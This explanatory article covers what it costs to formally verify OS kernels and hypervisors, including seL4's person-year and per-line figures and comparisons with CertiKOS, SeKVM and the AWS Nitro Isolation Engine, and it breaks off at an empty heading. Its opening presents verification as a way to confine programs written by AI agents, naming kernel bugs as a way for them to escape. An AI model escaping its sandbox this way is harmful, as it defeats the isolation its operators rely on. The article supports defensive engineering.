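# What it costs to prove an operating system kernel correct and keep the proof current

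## What is a verified kernel, and why does proving one take so much work?

A verified kernel is an operating system kernel whose developers have proved, with a computer checking every step, that its code does what a written specification requires. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and keeps programs apart. Verification has practical importance for AI agents that write and run their own programs, because a kernel or a hypervisor (software that keeps several virtual machines apart on one computer) ultimately confines those programs, and one bug in it can be enough to let them escape.

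A proof could rule out whole classes of such bugs, but the long-standing objection is that it takes too much work. Klein's overview *Operating System Verification*, written before the best-known kernel proof was complete, reported that industry still considered full proofs of such low-level code intractable, even at about 10,000 lines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists that proof, for a kernel called seL4, as taking about 20 person-years, equivalent to five people working full-time for four years.

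### Kernels, microkernels and hypervisors

Processors run ordinary programs in a restricted mode and the kernel in a privileged one. Programs use system calls to request memory or files from the kernel. The hardware does not protect the rest of the machine from the kernel, so any kernel bug can in principle do any amount of damage.

Mainstream kernels are also enormous. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) counts over 90,000 lines of Linux written in the programming language Rust and puts them at about 0.2 percent of the kernel, which implies some 45 million lines in all. Nobody has proved anything that size correct. A microkernel reduces the privileged part to a few mechanisms and runs drivers and file systems outside it, as ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. (Code size is usually measured in SLOC, source lines of code, which leaves out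 blank lines and comments.) A hypervisor does for virtual machines what a kernel does for programs, and the methods for proving one correct are much the same.

According to the paper *seL4* in *Communications of the ACM*, if the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel has no buffer overflows or null-pointer accesses, never frees memory that is still in use, never gets stuck inside a system call, and never crashes on a malicious argument.

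### Writing the specification

Giving a process (a running program) a page of memory is a small job that every kernel does, and it is enough to show where the work of a proof goes. A page is a fixed-size block, often 4,096 bytes. Each process has a page table, which the hardware uses to map the program's addresses to pages of physical memory. In this example, the process requests a specific page and the kernel only checks the request. *Hyperkernel* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, 2017) describes a research kernel that works this way.

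A specification is the precise statement of what the code must do. For this operation it needs two pieces of state. Let owner(n) be the process that holds page n, or "free", and let map(p, v) be the page behind address v in the table of process p, or "none". With N pages in the machine, the operation looks like this:

```
give(p, v, n)
  allowed if:  0 <= n < N,  owner(n) = free,  map(p, v) = none
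  afterwards:  owner(n) = p,  map(p, v) = n,  nothing else changes
  otherwise:   return an error,  nothing changes
```

Functional correctness means that the code does this for every input and every execution. A tester can try a few hundred page numbers, but the proof has to cover all of them, including −1. The words "nothing else changes" are important because they rule out code that hands over the right page but also damages another process's table.

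Specifications can be incomplete. This one doesn't require the kernel to wipe the page first, so a kernel that passed on a page still containing the previous owner's passwords would satisfy it.

### Finding the invariants

The specification describes a single step, while the user of a kernel wants a promise about every moment: no process can ever write to another's memory. Such a promise is an invariant, a fact about the system's state that every operation must preserve. Here it can take the form of an ownership rule:

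*If map(p, v) = n, then owner(n) = p.*

A page has only one owner, so under this rule two processes can never reach the same page. To prove the rule, one assumes it holds before an operation and shows that it still holds afterwards. In the give operation, the new table entry obeys the rule because the operation has just made p the owner of n. An older entry could break the rule only if it also pointed to n. But since the rule held before the operation, n would then already have had an owner, and the operation had checked that n was free. So no such entry exists.

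The reverse operation, release(p, v), clears the table entry at v and marks its page as free. The same argument is not enough here, because it doesn't rule out process p having page n at two addresses, v and w. Releasing v would then mark n as free while w still pointed to it, and the kernel could give n to another process. In this kernel a page never ends up at two addresses, because give accepts only free pages, but that has to be proved. So the verifier adds a second invariant, a one-address rule that no page appears twice in a page table, and both operations must be checked against that rule as well.

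Most of the work in a kernel proof is finding invariants and proving that every operation in the kernel preserves them. When an attempted proof fails, the failure reveals a fact that everybody had taken for granted. That fact becomes a new invariant, which must be checked even for operations that seem unrelated to it. Hyperkernel has 50 entry points for system calls and other events, so each new invariant can require up to 50 more checks. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports over 150 invariants, most of them interrelated. Establishing invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the larger of that proof's two stages.

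The hardest invariants in the seL4 proof concern releasing memory for reuse. Programs in seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that identify an object and carry rights to it, and the kernel keeps a tree of which capability came from which. Before reusing a region of memory, the kernel must ensure that nothing still refers to it. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel uses a single pointer comparison to check whether the region's capability has any children in the tree. This check is sufficient only because three invariants hold. Any object in use has a capability somewhere. Any capability to an object inside the region descends from the region's own capability. And if one object refers to another, the second holds enough information to find the first, so a deletion can clean up every reference.

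### Connecting the specification to the code

The argument so far has been about an idealised kernel. The real one is C code, in which owner is a field in an array and a page-table entry packs a page number and some permission bits into one machine word. A refinement proof links the two by showing that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed one.

The verifier first defines when an abstract state S and a concrete state C match, for instance when the owner field of every array element agrees with owner(n). The proof obligation for each operation, with any input x, is then:

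*If S matches C, then spec(S, x) matches code(C, x).*

If the C code and the simple model match before an operation, they still match after it. When the model permits several outcomes, such as "return any free page", the code may produce any one of them. Once this holds for every operation, anything proved about the model, including the ownership rule, is also true of the C code.

Low-level mistakes show up at this point. If a programmer stores n as a signed integer and checks only that n < N, a request for page −1 reads memory before the start of the array, and the proof fails. Klein and colleagues worked in two stages, first linking the abstract specification to a detailed executable one, then linking that to the C code. Before the second stage began in earnest, ordinary use and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typos,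 misread specifications or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Refinement does not catch a mistake that the specification and the code share. Nelson and colleagues made such a mistake in an operation similar to release. Their kernel let a program take back pages that held an address table for a hardware device while the device was still using the table, and the specification allowed this too. The team found the bug because they had also stated an isolation property, much like the ownership rule, and the specification violated it.

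All this assumes that `give` runs from start to finish undisturbed. On a machine with several processors, two of them could check at the same instant that page n is free, and both could hand it out. The 2009 seL4 proof avoided the problem by covering only one processor, with interrupts mostly switched off inside the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, addressed it in xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that they verified in 102 days with AI agents writing the proofs. In their logic, a proof can own memory. Allocating a page gives the caller's proof ownership of its 4,096 bytes, freeing the page requires giving that ownership back, and two proofs can never own the same bytes.

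### Proof assistants and SMT solvers

There are two main ways to find these arguments. Klein describes the choice between them as a trade-off between how much a logic can express and how much of the proving a machine can do alone.

With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL (used for seL4) or Rocq (used for xv6), people write the argument themselves and the tool checks each step. In the release proof, a person has to see that the case of two addresses matters and that the one-address rule rules it out. The language can express lists, trees and loops of any length, so it puts few limits on the kernel's design. But writing the proof takes a lot of time from people who understand both the kernel and the logic.

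An SMT solver settles many logical questions automatically, though people still write the specification, the invariants and the definition of matching states. The solver then searches for a counterexample, and if none can exist, the property holds. Otherwise, itAproduces a concrete test case. Without the one-address rule, the test case for release might be that process 1 has page 7 at addresses 3 and 5 and releases address 3. Nelson and colleagues used the Z3 solver to check all of Hyperkernel in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. Once their libraries were in place, one of them could verify a new system call within an hour.

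With an automated solver, the work moves into the kernel's design. Solvers perform poorly on loops whose length depends on the size of the system, so a process in Hyperkernel has to name the page it wants instead of having the kernel search for a free one. Cleaning up after a dead process would also take a loop, so ordinary programs do it, one page per call. The phrasing of an invariant matters too. To express that each page belongs to only one process, it works much better to record an owner for each page and state that looking up the owner of a process's page leads back to that process. The more obvious statement, that if two processes hold the same page they are the same process, is equivalent, but solvers handle it poorly in practice. Finding the workable version takes experience, and Nelson and colleagues say there is no general recipe.

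They also gave up the usual form of several standard Unix calls, which does not fit the scheme, and did not prove that the kernel's list of free pages is complete. A page missing from the list does not weaken isolation, because the list is only a hint and the kernel checks every page again before handing it over.

### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted base is everything that nobody has proved correct but that must be correct for the theorem to hold on the real machine. In 2009, seL4's trusted base included the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't need to trust the compiler because they proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, but they still rely on Rocq's checker and on a formal model of the RISC-V processor and the devices around it.

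Hardware models can be wrong. Work on page tables revealed that the official RISC-V model allowed one processor to restore a table entry that another had just cleared. This is the release problem again, this time in the hardware model.

A proof covers only what its theorem states, and only while its assumptions hold. For example, the xv6 theorem shows that a process cannot corrupt the kernel, but it does not rule out one process learning another's data.

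### Why one changed line breaks distant proofs

Suppose a programmer wants to let a process see a page it already owns at a second address. The programmer changes one line in give, replacing the condition "owner(n) = free" with "owner(n) = free or owner(n) = p". The ownership rule still holds, because the added case only allows pages that p already owns.

The one-address rule no longer holds. The proof of release depended on that rule, so it fails too, although nobody has edited release. The failure reflects a real security hole, because release would now mark a page as free while its old owner could still write to it through the other address. The next process to receive that page would then share it with the old owner.

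A sensible repair is to count how many table entries point to each page and free the page only when the count reaches zero. This is a quick change to the code, but the proof needs a new invariant, that the count is always correct. The proof must show that every operation that changes a page table preserves this invariant, and it needs a new argument wherever an old one used the one-address rule.

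seL4 had a case like this. After finishing the first stage of their proof, Klein and colleagues added a new kind of capability to speed up replies between programs. It worked once and then vanished. Until then the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The new kind came and went in the middle of other operations. The change touched less than 5 percent of the code, but some of the conditions it needed turned out to be false, and the team had to alter existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

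Some dependences are harder to spot. When xv6 loads a program, a loop adds pages at higher and higher addresses, and the kernel would halt if the loop reached an address at the very top that is always in use. A malicious program file can request pages up to that address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could show that the kernel never halts there, because the loop takes a page of physical memory at every step and the machine would run out long before the top. If someone later changed the loop to reserve addresses without taking memory, that proof would no longer hold.

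A small edit to the xv6 source can force repairs to proofs about functions whose source has not changed, because the xv6 proof is about the compiled kernel and the edit can shift addresses and instructions throughout the binary. Proofs about C source, like the original one for seL4, avoid these repairs but rely on the compiler being correct.

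## How many person-years did the seL4 proofs take?

The proof that seL4's C code matches its specification took about 20 person-years, but the team went on to prove much more. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) lists the effort for each piece of work up to that point. The entries add up to 31.2 person-years, of which 2.2 went into designing and writing the kernel and 29 into proofs and the tools that supported them.

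| Work | Person-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | estimate |
| Reusable tools, libraries and the model of C | 9 | estimate |
| Specifications | 0.5 | estimate |
| First refinement (abstract to executable specification) | 8 | estimate |
| Second refinement (executable specification to C) | 3 | estimate |
| Fast path for messages | 0.4 | weekly count |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 | weekly count |
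| Compiled binary | 2 | estimate |
| Model of how capabilities are distributed (capDL) | 2 | weekly count |
| **Total** | **31.2** | |

Only 6.5 of these person-years, about a fifth, come from a rigorous count, in which the team went through every contributor's work week by week. Klein and colleagues describe the other entries, including the figure for the entire original correctness proof, as rough, conservative estimates. These estimates may be somewhat high, since recounting lowered the figure for the integrity proof from 10 person-months to 7.4 and the figure for the confidentiality proof from about 51 to 40.7.

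The table also has no line for the analysis of the kernel's worst-case running times, the proof about the program that sets up a system at start-up, or routine upkeep of the proofs after 2009.

### The correctness proof

Almost half of the 20.5 person-years spent on the correctness proof went into work that is not specific to seL4. Proving anything about the kernel's C code in Isabelle first required an exact definition of what C code means. The team wrote one for a large subset of the language, treating memory as raw bytes at addresses, as kernel programmers do. They also built a program that reads C into Isabelle, along with proof automation and general libraries. Another kernel project could reuse all of this.

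The table lists only half a person-year for the specifications, partly because it counts the 2 person-years spent on a prototype as kernel development. The kernel's designers first wrote this working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into the executable specification. Setting up the translator took three months. Rewriting the prototype in C took only 2 person-months.

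The scheduler, which decides what runs next, illustrates how the two refinements divided the remaining work. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread (a strand of execution within a program) that is ready. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues, one for each priority level. The queues duplicate information in the threads' states, so the first refinement needs an invariant that the two agree. The second refinement must show that the C code, with its pointers and arrays, performs the same search.

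Invariants took 80 percent of the effort on the first refinement, or about 6.4 person-years. A microkernel's invariants are hard to prove because its few parts are so tightly connected that little can be proved about one without looking at the rest. Some were still easy. For large parts of the code, Isabelle could prove automatically that references point to objects of the right type. It was harder to prove that references stay valid when the kernel removes an object or reuses its memory for another type. This is the main reason the kernel needs so many other invariants, including the ones about capabilities and their descendants.

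The 80 percent also reflects the team's decision to move effort out of the proofs that relate two descriptions and into invariants, which involve only one description at a time. The team made the executable specification so detailed that the first stage already contained about 90 percent of all the invariants. The C stage could rely on those and needed no invariants about the C code itself, which helps explain why it took 3 person-years when the first stage took 8.

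### What the proofs found

Testing and ordinary use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the second refinement started in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. These numbers are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because the 16 came from student projects and a port, not from a systematic test campaign. Three person-years of proof work for 144 defects is about a week per defect, and most of the defects were simple slips. In one place, for example, the code compared the interrupt controller's result with the wrong "no interrupt" value. That is a lot of work for finding bugs, but the proof also showed that no defects remained in the verified C code, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

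None of the 144 bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement had already caught those. That refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs, typically side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, or missing checks on a program's input. The rest made the proof easier, as did 54 further changes to the C code.

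Later proofs uncovered far fewer problems. Verifying the fast path revealed a few defects in rare cases. The checks added to fix them increased the time per message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and further tuning reduced it to 227. The integrity proof revealed no kernel behaviour that broke integrity, and the work on the compiled binary revealed no genuine compiler bugs.

### The fast path, the binary and the starting state

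Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, because drivers and file systems are programs too. seL4 therefore has a fast path, 287 lines of hand-tuned C for the most common kinds of message. In one set of measurements a call took 220 cycles on the fast path and 1,522 on the ordinary route. Proving that both routes have the same effect took one experienced engineer 5 person-months, working part-time over seven months. The fast path does the same things as the ordinary route in a different order, so much of the proof shows that the reordering makes no difference.

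Two people spent about 2 person-years over 20 months on the binary verification, which removed the need to trust the compiler. For each C function, tools extract the meaning of the compiled machine code and use SMT solvers to check that it matches the C. The result covers the kernel compiled at a lower optimisation setting than usual, except for a few low-level functions and the fast path. At that setting, ordinary system calls took 15 to 27 percent more cycles and the fast path took 38 percent more. At the usual setting, the check succeeded for 214 of 266 functions.

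A proof that seL4 enforces a security policy is no use if the system starts in a state that already violates the policy. The language capDL describes exactly which objects exist and which program holds which capability, and a set-up program can read such a description and create the system. Writing a model of the kernel at capDL's level of detail took 7.2 person-months, and proving that the abstract specification refines this model took 17.2.

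### Why confidentiality cost five times as much as integrity

Proving that a program cannot change data without authority (integrity) took 7.4 person-months, and proving that it cannot learn data without authority (confidentiality) took 40.7 person-months.

Integrity means that every change a single kernel call makes to the system is one that the policy permits. If the abstract specification has this property, refinement extends it to the C code with no extra work, so the team did not have to reason about the C code in the integrity proof. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof on the source code would have taken at least ten times as long.

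The way the team stated the property also helped. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) describes a policy that groups everything in the system under labels and lets a program change anything under its own label. Such broad rules are easy to apply, and the policy stays fixed while the kernel's detailed records of authority change. Two earlier attempts to use a classic model of capability systems ran into trouble because one seL4 call corresponds to several steps of that model, and capabilities can move or vanish between steps.

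Confidentiality needs a comparison between two possible runs. Looking at program A before and after a step shows that its data changed, but not whether the change revealed anything about program B. So the proof has to take two states that look the same to A but differ in B's secrets, run the kernel from both, and show that they still look the same to A. (The full definition also allows for information that the policy lets through.)

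This property does not automatically survive refinement. Suppose a specification allows an operation to set x to either 0 or 1, and the code does this:

```
if (secret)  x = 0;
else         x = 1;
```

The code is a correct refinement because it only produces permitted values, but anyone who can read x learns the secret. seL4's abstract specification left many such choices open, including the scheduler's. The team had to remove every choice that a program could observe and repair the correctness proof to match, which took 18.5 person-months. They also spent 1.8 person-months on a new scheduler that rotates between isolated groups of programs in a fixed order, because the old one's decisions could leak information.

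That leaves 20.4 person-months for the confidentiality proof, nearly three times the figure for integrity. Preparation took the other half of the effort. The theorem also has stricter conditions. Device interrupts must be off, so drivers have to keep checking their devices, and the theorem gives very little assurance against leaks through timing.

### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, and the full table includes higher ones. The figures differ mostly because they include different work.

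| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 11 | The two refinement proofs |
| 12 | The kernel-specific verification, probably the 11 plus specifications |
| 20 | The refinement proofs and the reusable tools (20.5 with specifications) |
| 22 | The same, plus designing and writing the kernel (22.7 with specifications) |
| 25 | An older total, with two different definitions |
| 29 to 31 | Everything proved by 2014, without or with writing the kernel |

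Several of these figures still appear in recent papers. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 person-years for the verification tasks, which seems to include writing the kernel. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system that runs on seL4, gives about 12.

The figure of 25 person-years is the hardest to interpret because sources use it for different work. Klein's 2010 paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, uses it for the verification alone, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, uses it for design, documentation, implementation and verification together. Toby Murray, a co-author of the 2014 paper, wrote on the seL4 mailing list in 2015 that people often quoted a figure around 25 in 2012, and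 that the 2014 paper should now be the authority. That paper gives 22.7 person-years for design and correctness together.

The size of the proof also depends on what is counted. *seL4* lists 110,000 lines for the first refinement and 55,000 for the second, or 165,000 in all. The framework, libraries and tool-generated proofs bring the total to 200,000. (Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 as manually written, which doesn't fit the 2009 account.) The 165,000 lines correspond to the 11 person-years, and the 200,000 lines to the 20. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) instead pairs 200,000 lines with 11 person-years, which implies about 18,000 lines per person-year. The correct pairings give 15,000 for the kernel-specific proofs and 10,000 for everything.

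Both sizes are also 2009 figures. According to seL4's history page, the team finished the correctness proof on 29 July of that year, when it removed the last "sorry" (Isabelle's marker for a statement assumed but not yet proved). By 2014 the team had 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, and *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) put the proofs at more than a million lines.

### The cost per line of code

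Klein and colleagues put the cost of the 22.7 person-years spent designing, writing and verifying seL4 at $362 per line of code. They expect a similar project to need only 8 person-years, or $127 per line. For 8,700 lines of C, the first figure implies a total of a little over $3 million, or about $139,000 per person-year. The second implies nearly the same cost per person-year.

The paper's figure of $78 per line for the security proofs does not match that rate. At that rate, the 4.1 person-years in the table would cost about $65 per line, and $78 would require about 4.9 person-years. One guess is that the $78 figure adds the new 7.4 person-months for integrity to the 51 for confidentiality from before the recount, which makes 4.9 person-years. At the paper's rate, the whole table comes to about $500 per line.

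Cost figures from different years are even easier to confuse than person-years. In 2010 Klein gave $700 per line for 25 person-years and just under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel itself. That is about $28 per line for each person-year, compared with about $16 in 2014. The fall from $700 to $362 therefore mostly reflects a lower price for labour and is little evidence that the proof got cheaper. For the same reason, the $350 in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* is close to the $362 from 2014, even though the first covers 12 person-years and the second 22.7.

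microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from within the seL4 team, gives a cost below $400 per line and says that this excludes one-off investments in tools and libraries. But the $362 figure includes 9 person-years spent on them. Without those 9 person-years, the cost would be about $220 per line.

These numbers are usually compared with the cost of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Its levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and an industry rule of thumb puts EAL6 at $1,000 per line of code, which would be $8.7 million for seL4. The 2009 paper gave $10,000 per line and $87 million. Klein and colleagues later called the per-line figure an embarrassing typo, but the total was also ten times too high.

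On the corrected figure, seL4 cost a little over a third as much per line as an EAL6 certification, and its proof reaches the C code, which even EAL7 does not require. Klein conceded that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties and verification is only one part of the process. The evidence for the EAL6 figure may also be weak. microkerneldude traces a figure of about $1,000 per line to Green Hills, a company estimating the full cost of its own high-assurance microkernel, from design to certification, whereas the $362 for seL4 does not include certification.

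### The forecast for a second kernel

The $127 per line is a forecast by the original team. Klein and colleagues expect a new kernel verified with the same methods to take 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development. The 2009 paper gives the same forecast. In between, Klein more cautiously expected 10 person-years, maybe 8, for a similar amount of code and the same team.

A second project that kept to Isabelle and the same subset of C could reuse the tools, which took 9 person-years to build. That would reduce the correctness proof from 20.5 person-years to 11.5. Reducing it further to 6 would require the kernel-specific work to go almost twice as fast, and the only support for that is the team's sense of what it had learned. The team never tested this by redoing seL4, and a team without its experience would presumably need longer.

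Even if the forecast of 8 person-years is right, how large it looks depends on how much effort an unverified kernel takes. Klein and colleagues call it only twice the normal effort, based on a program called SLOCCount, which estimates effort from the number of lines of code and gives 4 person-years for seL4. Pistachio, an earlier microkernel of the same family, took about 6 person-years to develop without any proof. But the seL4 team designed and wrote their own kernel in 2.2 person-years, and 8 is more than three and a half times that.

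## What did other verified kernels and hypervisors cost?

Later teams report much less effort than the 20 person-years spent on seL4's correctness proof. CertiKOS, a multicore kernel, took about 4 person-years, and SeKVM, a version of the hypervisor in Linux, took 2. Better methods and tools explain part of the difference. The teams also saved effort by proving less, or by designing the whole kernel around the proof.

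### CertiKOS and its layers

In *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019) describe mC2, a kernel they built with the CertiKOS proof framework. It has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly. It is also a hypervisor, and 15 of its 29 verified system calls are for running virtual machines. On an unmanned ground vehicle, mC2 ran three copies of Ubuntu Linux on separate cores, so that an attacker who took over one could not reach the others.

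The original seL4 proof covered only one processor. In mC2, several cores run kernel code at the same time, and each shared structure has its own lock. Some researchers had thought such a kernel would be impossible to verify in practice, or would at least take far more work than a sequential one.

CertiKOS splits the kernel into many layers. The code in each layer uses only the operations that lower layers provide, and every operation has a specification. Once the team has proved that a layer's code matches its specification, proofs about higher layers rely on the specification instead of the code.

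Gu and colleagues illustrate this with a ticket lock, which works like the numbered tickets at a shop counter. The lock stores two numbers, the next ticket to hand out and the ticket whose turn it is. To acquire the lock, a core takes a ticket in one indivisible step and then keeps reading the second number until it matches the ticket. To release the lock, the core adds one to the second number.

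Suppose a function called foo acquires this lock, performs two operations f and g on shared data, and releases the lock. If two cores each call foo, their individual steps can interleave in a great many ways. The proof records each run as a log of events and shows, layer by layer, that a long log has the same effect as a shorter one:

```
hardware:    1 takes ticket, 2 takes ticket, 2 reads, 1 reads, 1 runs f, ...
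lock layer:  1 acquires, 1 runs f, 1 runs g, 1 releases, 2 acquires, ...
foo layer:   1 runs foo, 2 runs foo
```

At the top level, only two histories remain, one in which core 1 goes first and one in which core 2 does. Anyone verifying code that calls foo can ignore the lock.

### How the proof handles several cores

The proof examines one core at a time and represents the others with a function that takes the log so far and returns the events they add before the chosen core's next step. The proof must hold for every such function that obeys certain rules, for example that a core holding a lock releases it within a fixed number of steps. The team must also show that each core's code obeys these rules. The proofs for each core then combine into a theorem about the whole machine, and the team can verify most of the kernel with ordinary methods for sequential code.

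On real hardware, another core can act between any two instructions, which would give the proof too many cases to consider. The team therefore added two operations, pull and push, that exist only in the proof. A core must pull a block of shared memory before using it, which makes the block invalid for every other core. It must push the block back afterwards. If no core ever touches a block it has not pulled, there are no data races, meaning that cores never use the same memory without coordinating. Other cores also cannot affect the block between the pull and the push, so the proof only has to consider interference at pulls, pushes and indivisible instructions.

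The theorem also guarantees that every system call eventually returns, so no core can wait forever for a lock. If every core gets a turn within n steps and every lock holder releases the lock within m steps, the waiting loop ends after at most n × m × (number of cores) rounds.

The team's first ticket lock passed all its tests, but the proof exposed a bug. A core waited while the number being served was *less than* its own ticket. Tickets are 32-bit numbers, so the count returns to 0 after about 4.3 billion of them. A core with ticket 0 would then take the lock without waiting, even if another core held it, because no ticket number is less than 0. The team also found that a queue from a popular operating systems textbook could leave a thread asleep forever.

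### What CertiKOS cost

The whole kernel took about 4 person-years, two for mCertiKOS, an earlier single-core version, and two for the move to several cores. Of the second two, about one went into the new framework and one into verifying new features such as dynamic memory management, virtual machines, locks and schedulers. Layers of the old kernel that touched only private data could move to the new one directly. Gu and colleagues count about 50,000 lines of proof scripts for the concurrency features, 40,000 lines of definitions, lemmas and invariants, and 5,249 lines of additional specifications.

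Papers about other kernels sometimes report that CertiKOS took 2 or 3 person-years. The figure of 2 covers only the move from one core to several.

Even 4 person-years is only about a third of the 11.5 that seL4's team spent on its kernel-specific specifications and proofs. The layers probably explain part of the gap, because they limit the connections between parts of the kernel, while seL4's parts are tightly linked. *The Scalability of CertiKOS*, a commentary published with the paper, attributes the result to "ruthless and disciplined" modularity, which also left the C code unusually well structured.

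The team also started with CompCert, a C compiler that already had a correctness proof, and adapted it, so their theorem covers the assembly code. seL4's team needed about 2 extra person-years to connect their proof to the compiled binary.

The mC2 theorem still depends on a good deal that has not been proved. The hardware model covers only a small part of an x86 processor, so the boot loader, the code that initialises the processors and some drivers have no proof. The model also assumes that all cores see indivisible operations in one common order. Real x86 chips order operations less strictly. Gu and colleagues believe the proof would carry over, but they say this needs more work. Reviewers also have to check 450 lines specifying the system calls and 943 lines describing the hardware.

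Code not designed for verification may take more effort to verify. Another team spent 5.5 person-years verifying μC/OS-II, a commercial real-time kernel, with the same proof assistant, Rocq.

### SeKVM: moving the trusted part out of Linux

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, has more than 2 million lines of code, including the Linux code it is integrated with. Researchers at Columbia University made a proof feasible by moving the code that protects virtual machines into a small core, KCore, and giving only that core the Arm processor's hypervisor privileges. The rest of KVM still provides the hypervisor's features but has no direct access to the virtual machines' data.

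*A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor*, a set of reading notes on the project, lists 3,800 lines of code for KCore, 32,700 lines of specifications and proofs, and two person-years of verification. KCore also uses a separately verified cryptographic library. The proof shows that KCore protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM, assuming that the system starts in a good state and that virtual machines do not disclose their own secrets.

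Li, Li and colleagues used Rocq and layers like those of CertiKOS to verify several versions of KVM, with a hardware model that includes shared page tables and caches. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes the result as a proof about a model of KVM, and notes that it also holds under relaxed memory, where cores may see each other's writes in different orders. The mC2 proof does not cover relaxed memory. A later tool, Spoq, automated more of the work on the C code and reduced SeKVM's verification effort by 70 percent.

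The two person-years of work left part of KVM unverified. A bug in that part can still crash a virtual machine or stop it from running, but it cannot expose the machine's data.

### Ironclad and the push-button verifiers

Ironclad, a Microsoft Research project, took about 3 person-years and verified security-sensitive applications together with the libraries and drivers under them. The team worked in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications and proofs alongside the code and an SMT solver checks them. To get this automation, they gave up C and most existing code. For the kernel, they relied on an earlier one called Verve, whose proof covers only safety. It shows that Verve cannot corrupt memory, but not that it does its job correctly. Ironclad's 3 person-years therefore do not include proving a kernel functionally correct.

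Hyperkernel's developers relied even more heavily on a solver, which they used to check the compiler's intermediate version of the C code. They reported that a new system call took under an hour, but that excludes the work of designing the interface and building the libraries.

Serval, a 2019 tool from the same line of research, made the method easier to reuse. Users write an interpreter for a processor's instructions, and Serval turns it into a verifier for compiled programs. Its developers applied it to versions of CertiKOS and Komodo, a monitor that protects isolated programs. They had to adapt both systems for the solver, and the method still required bounded loops and a single core.

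### Atmosphere and VeriSMo: verified Rust

Lattuada, Hance and colleagues write in *Verus* that much of the earlier success in verifying systems took "heroic developer effort", relied on logics built for one domain, or sacrificed expressiveness for automation. Their tool, Verus, adds specifications and proofs to ordinary Rust and passes them to an SMT solver. The Rust compiler enforces ownership rules that control which part of a program may change a piece of data, so the proof does not have to rule out unexpected changes through another pointer.

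Atmosphere is a microkernel written in Rust and verified with Verus. Its developers proved that it is functionally correct, that its memory never overlaps with user programs' memory, and that no memory leaks. The kernel runs under one big lock with interrupts off, so each system call behaves as a single uninterrupted step. The developers also left out capabilities, which account for many of seL4's hardest invariants. Unlike Hyperkernel, Atmosphere can use linked lists, and it lets processes share pages by counting how many times each page is mapped. An early prototype needed about 7.5 lines of proof per line of code.

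VeriSMo solves a related problem with the same tool. In confidential computing, the processor protects a virtual machine from the cloud provider's hypervisor. VeriSMo is a small security module that runs inside such a machine on AMD processors. The hypervisor can interrupt it and change the hardware's state at any moment, so the developers split the proof into two layers, one for the hypervisor's interference and one for VeriSMo's own concurrency. While writing the proof, they found a condition for confidentiality that had been overlooked in AMD's own module. VeriSMo performs about as well as a version in C. It protects one virtual machine and does not replace the hypervisor.

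### Verisoft XT's unfinished proof

The most ambitious attempt was Verisoft XT, a project in which Microsoft and German research groups worked from 2007 to 2010 to verify Microsoft's commercial hypervisor, Hyper-V. Hyper-V had roughly 100,000 lines of C, more than ten times as many as seL4. The project used VCC, a verifier for concurrent C code that uses a solver to check annotations programmers add to the code.

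When the project ended, the researchers had verified some difficult parts of the code but had not proved a theorem about the whole hypervisor. VCC, like any verifier for C, assumes that a program has a working stack and well-behaved memory. A hypervisor has to set these up itself and avoid damaging them, so a complete proof also needed a theory connecting the verified C code to the hardware. Several of the researchers were still developing that theory in 2013.

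These groups had plenty of experience with large proofs. The earlier Verisoft project reported about 245,000 proof steps, according to Trustworthy Systems.

### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) started from a similar position, with a commercial hypervisor not designed for proof. The Nitro Hypervisor runs and isolates the virtual machines that customers rent through AWS's EC2 service, and it also contains device drivers and business logic. Instead of trying to verify all of this, AWS wrote a new component in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine, to enforce isolation, and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' data.

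The hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it must go through the engine to access a virtual machine's memory or registers, and the engine checks each request. The engine also controls the tables that translate what a virtual machine treats as physical memory into real memory. These tables do for virtual machines what page tables do for processes. SeKVM splits KVM in much the same way.

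The isolation engine is the core of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut*, reported the launch of the first EC2 machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor on 10 June 2026. The engine runs by default on all of these machines.

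#### What AWS proved

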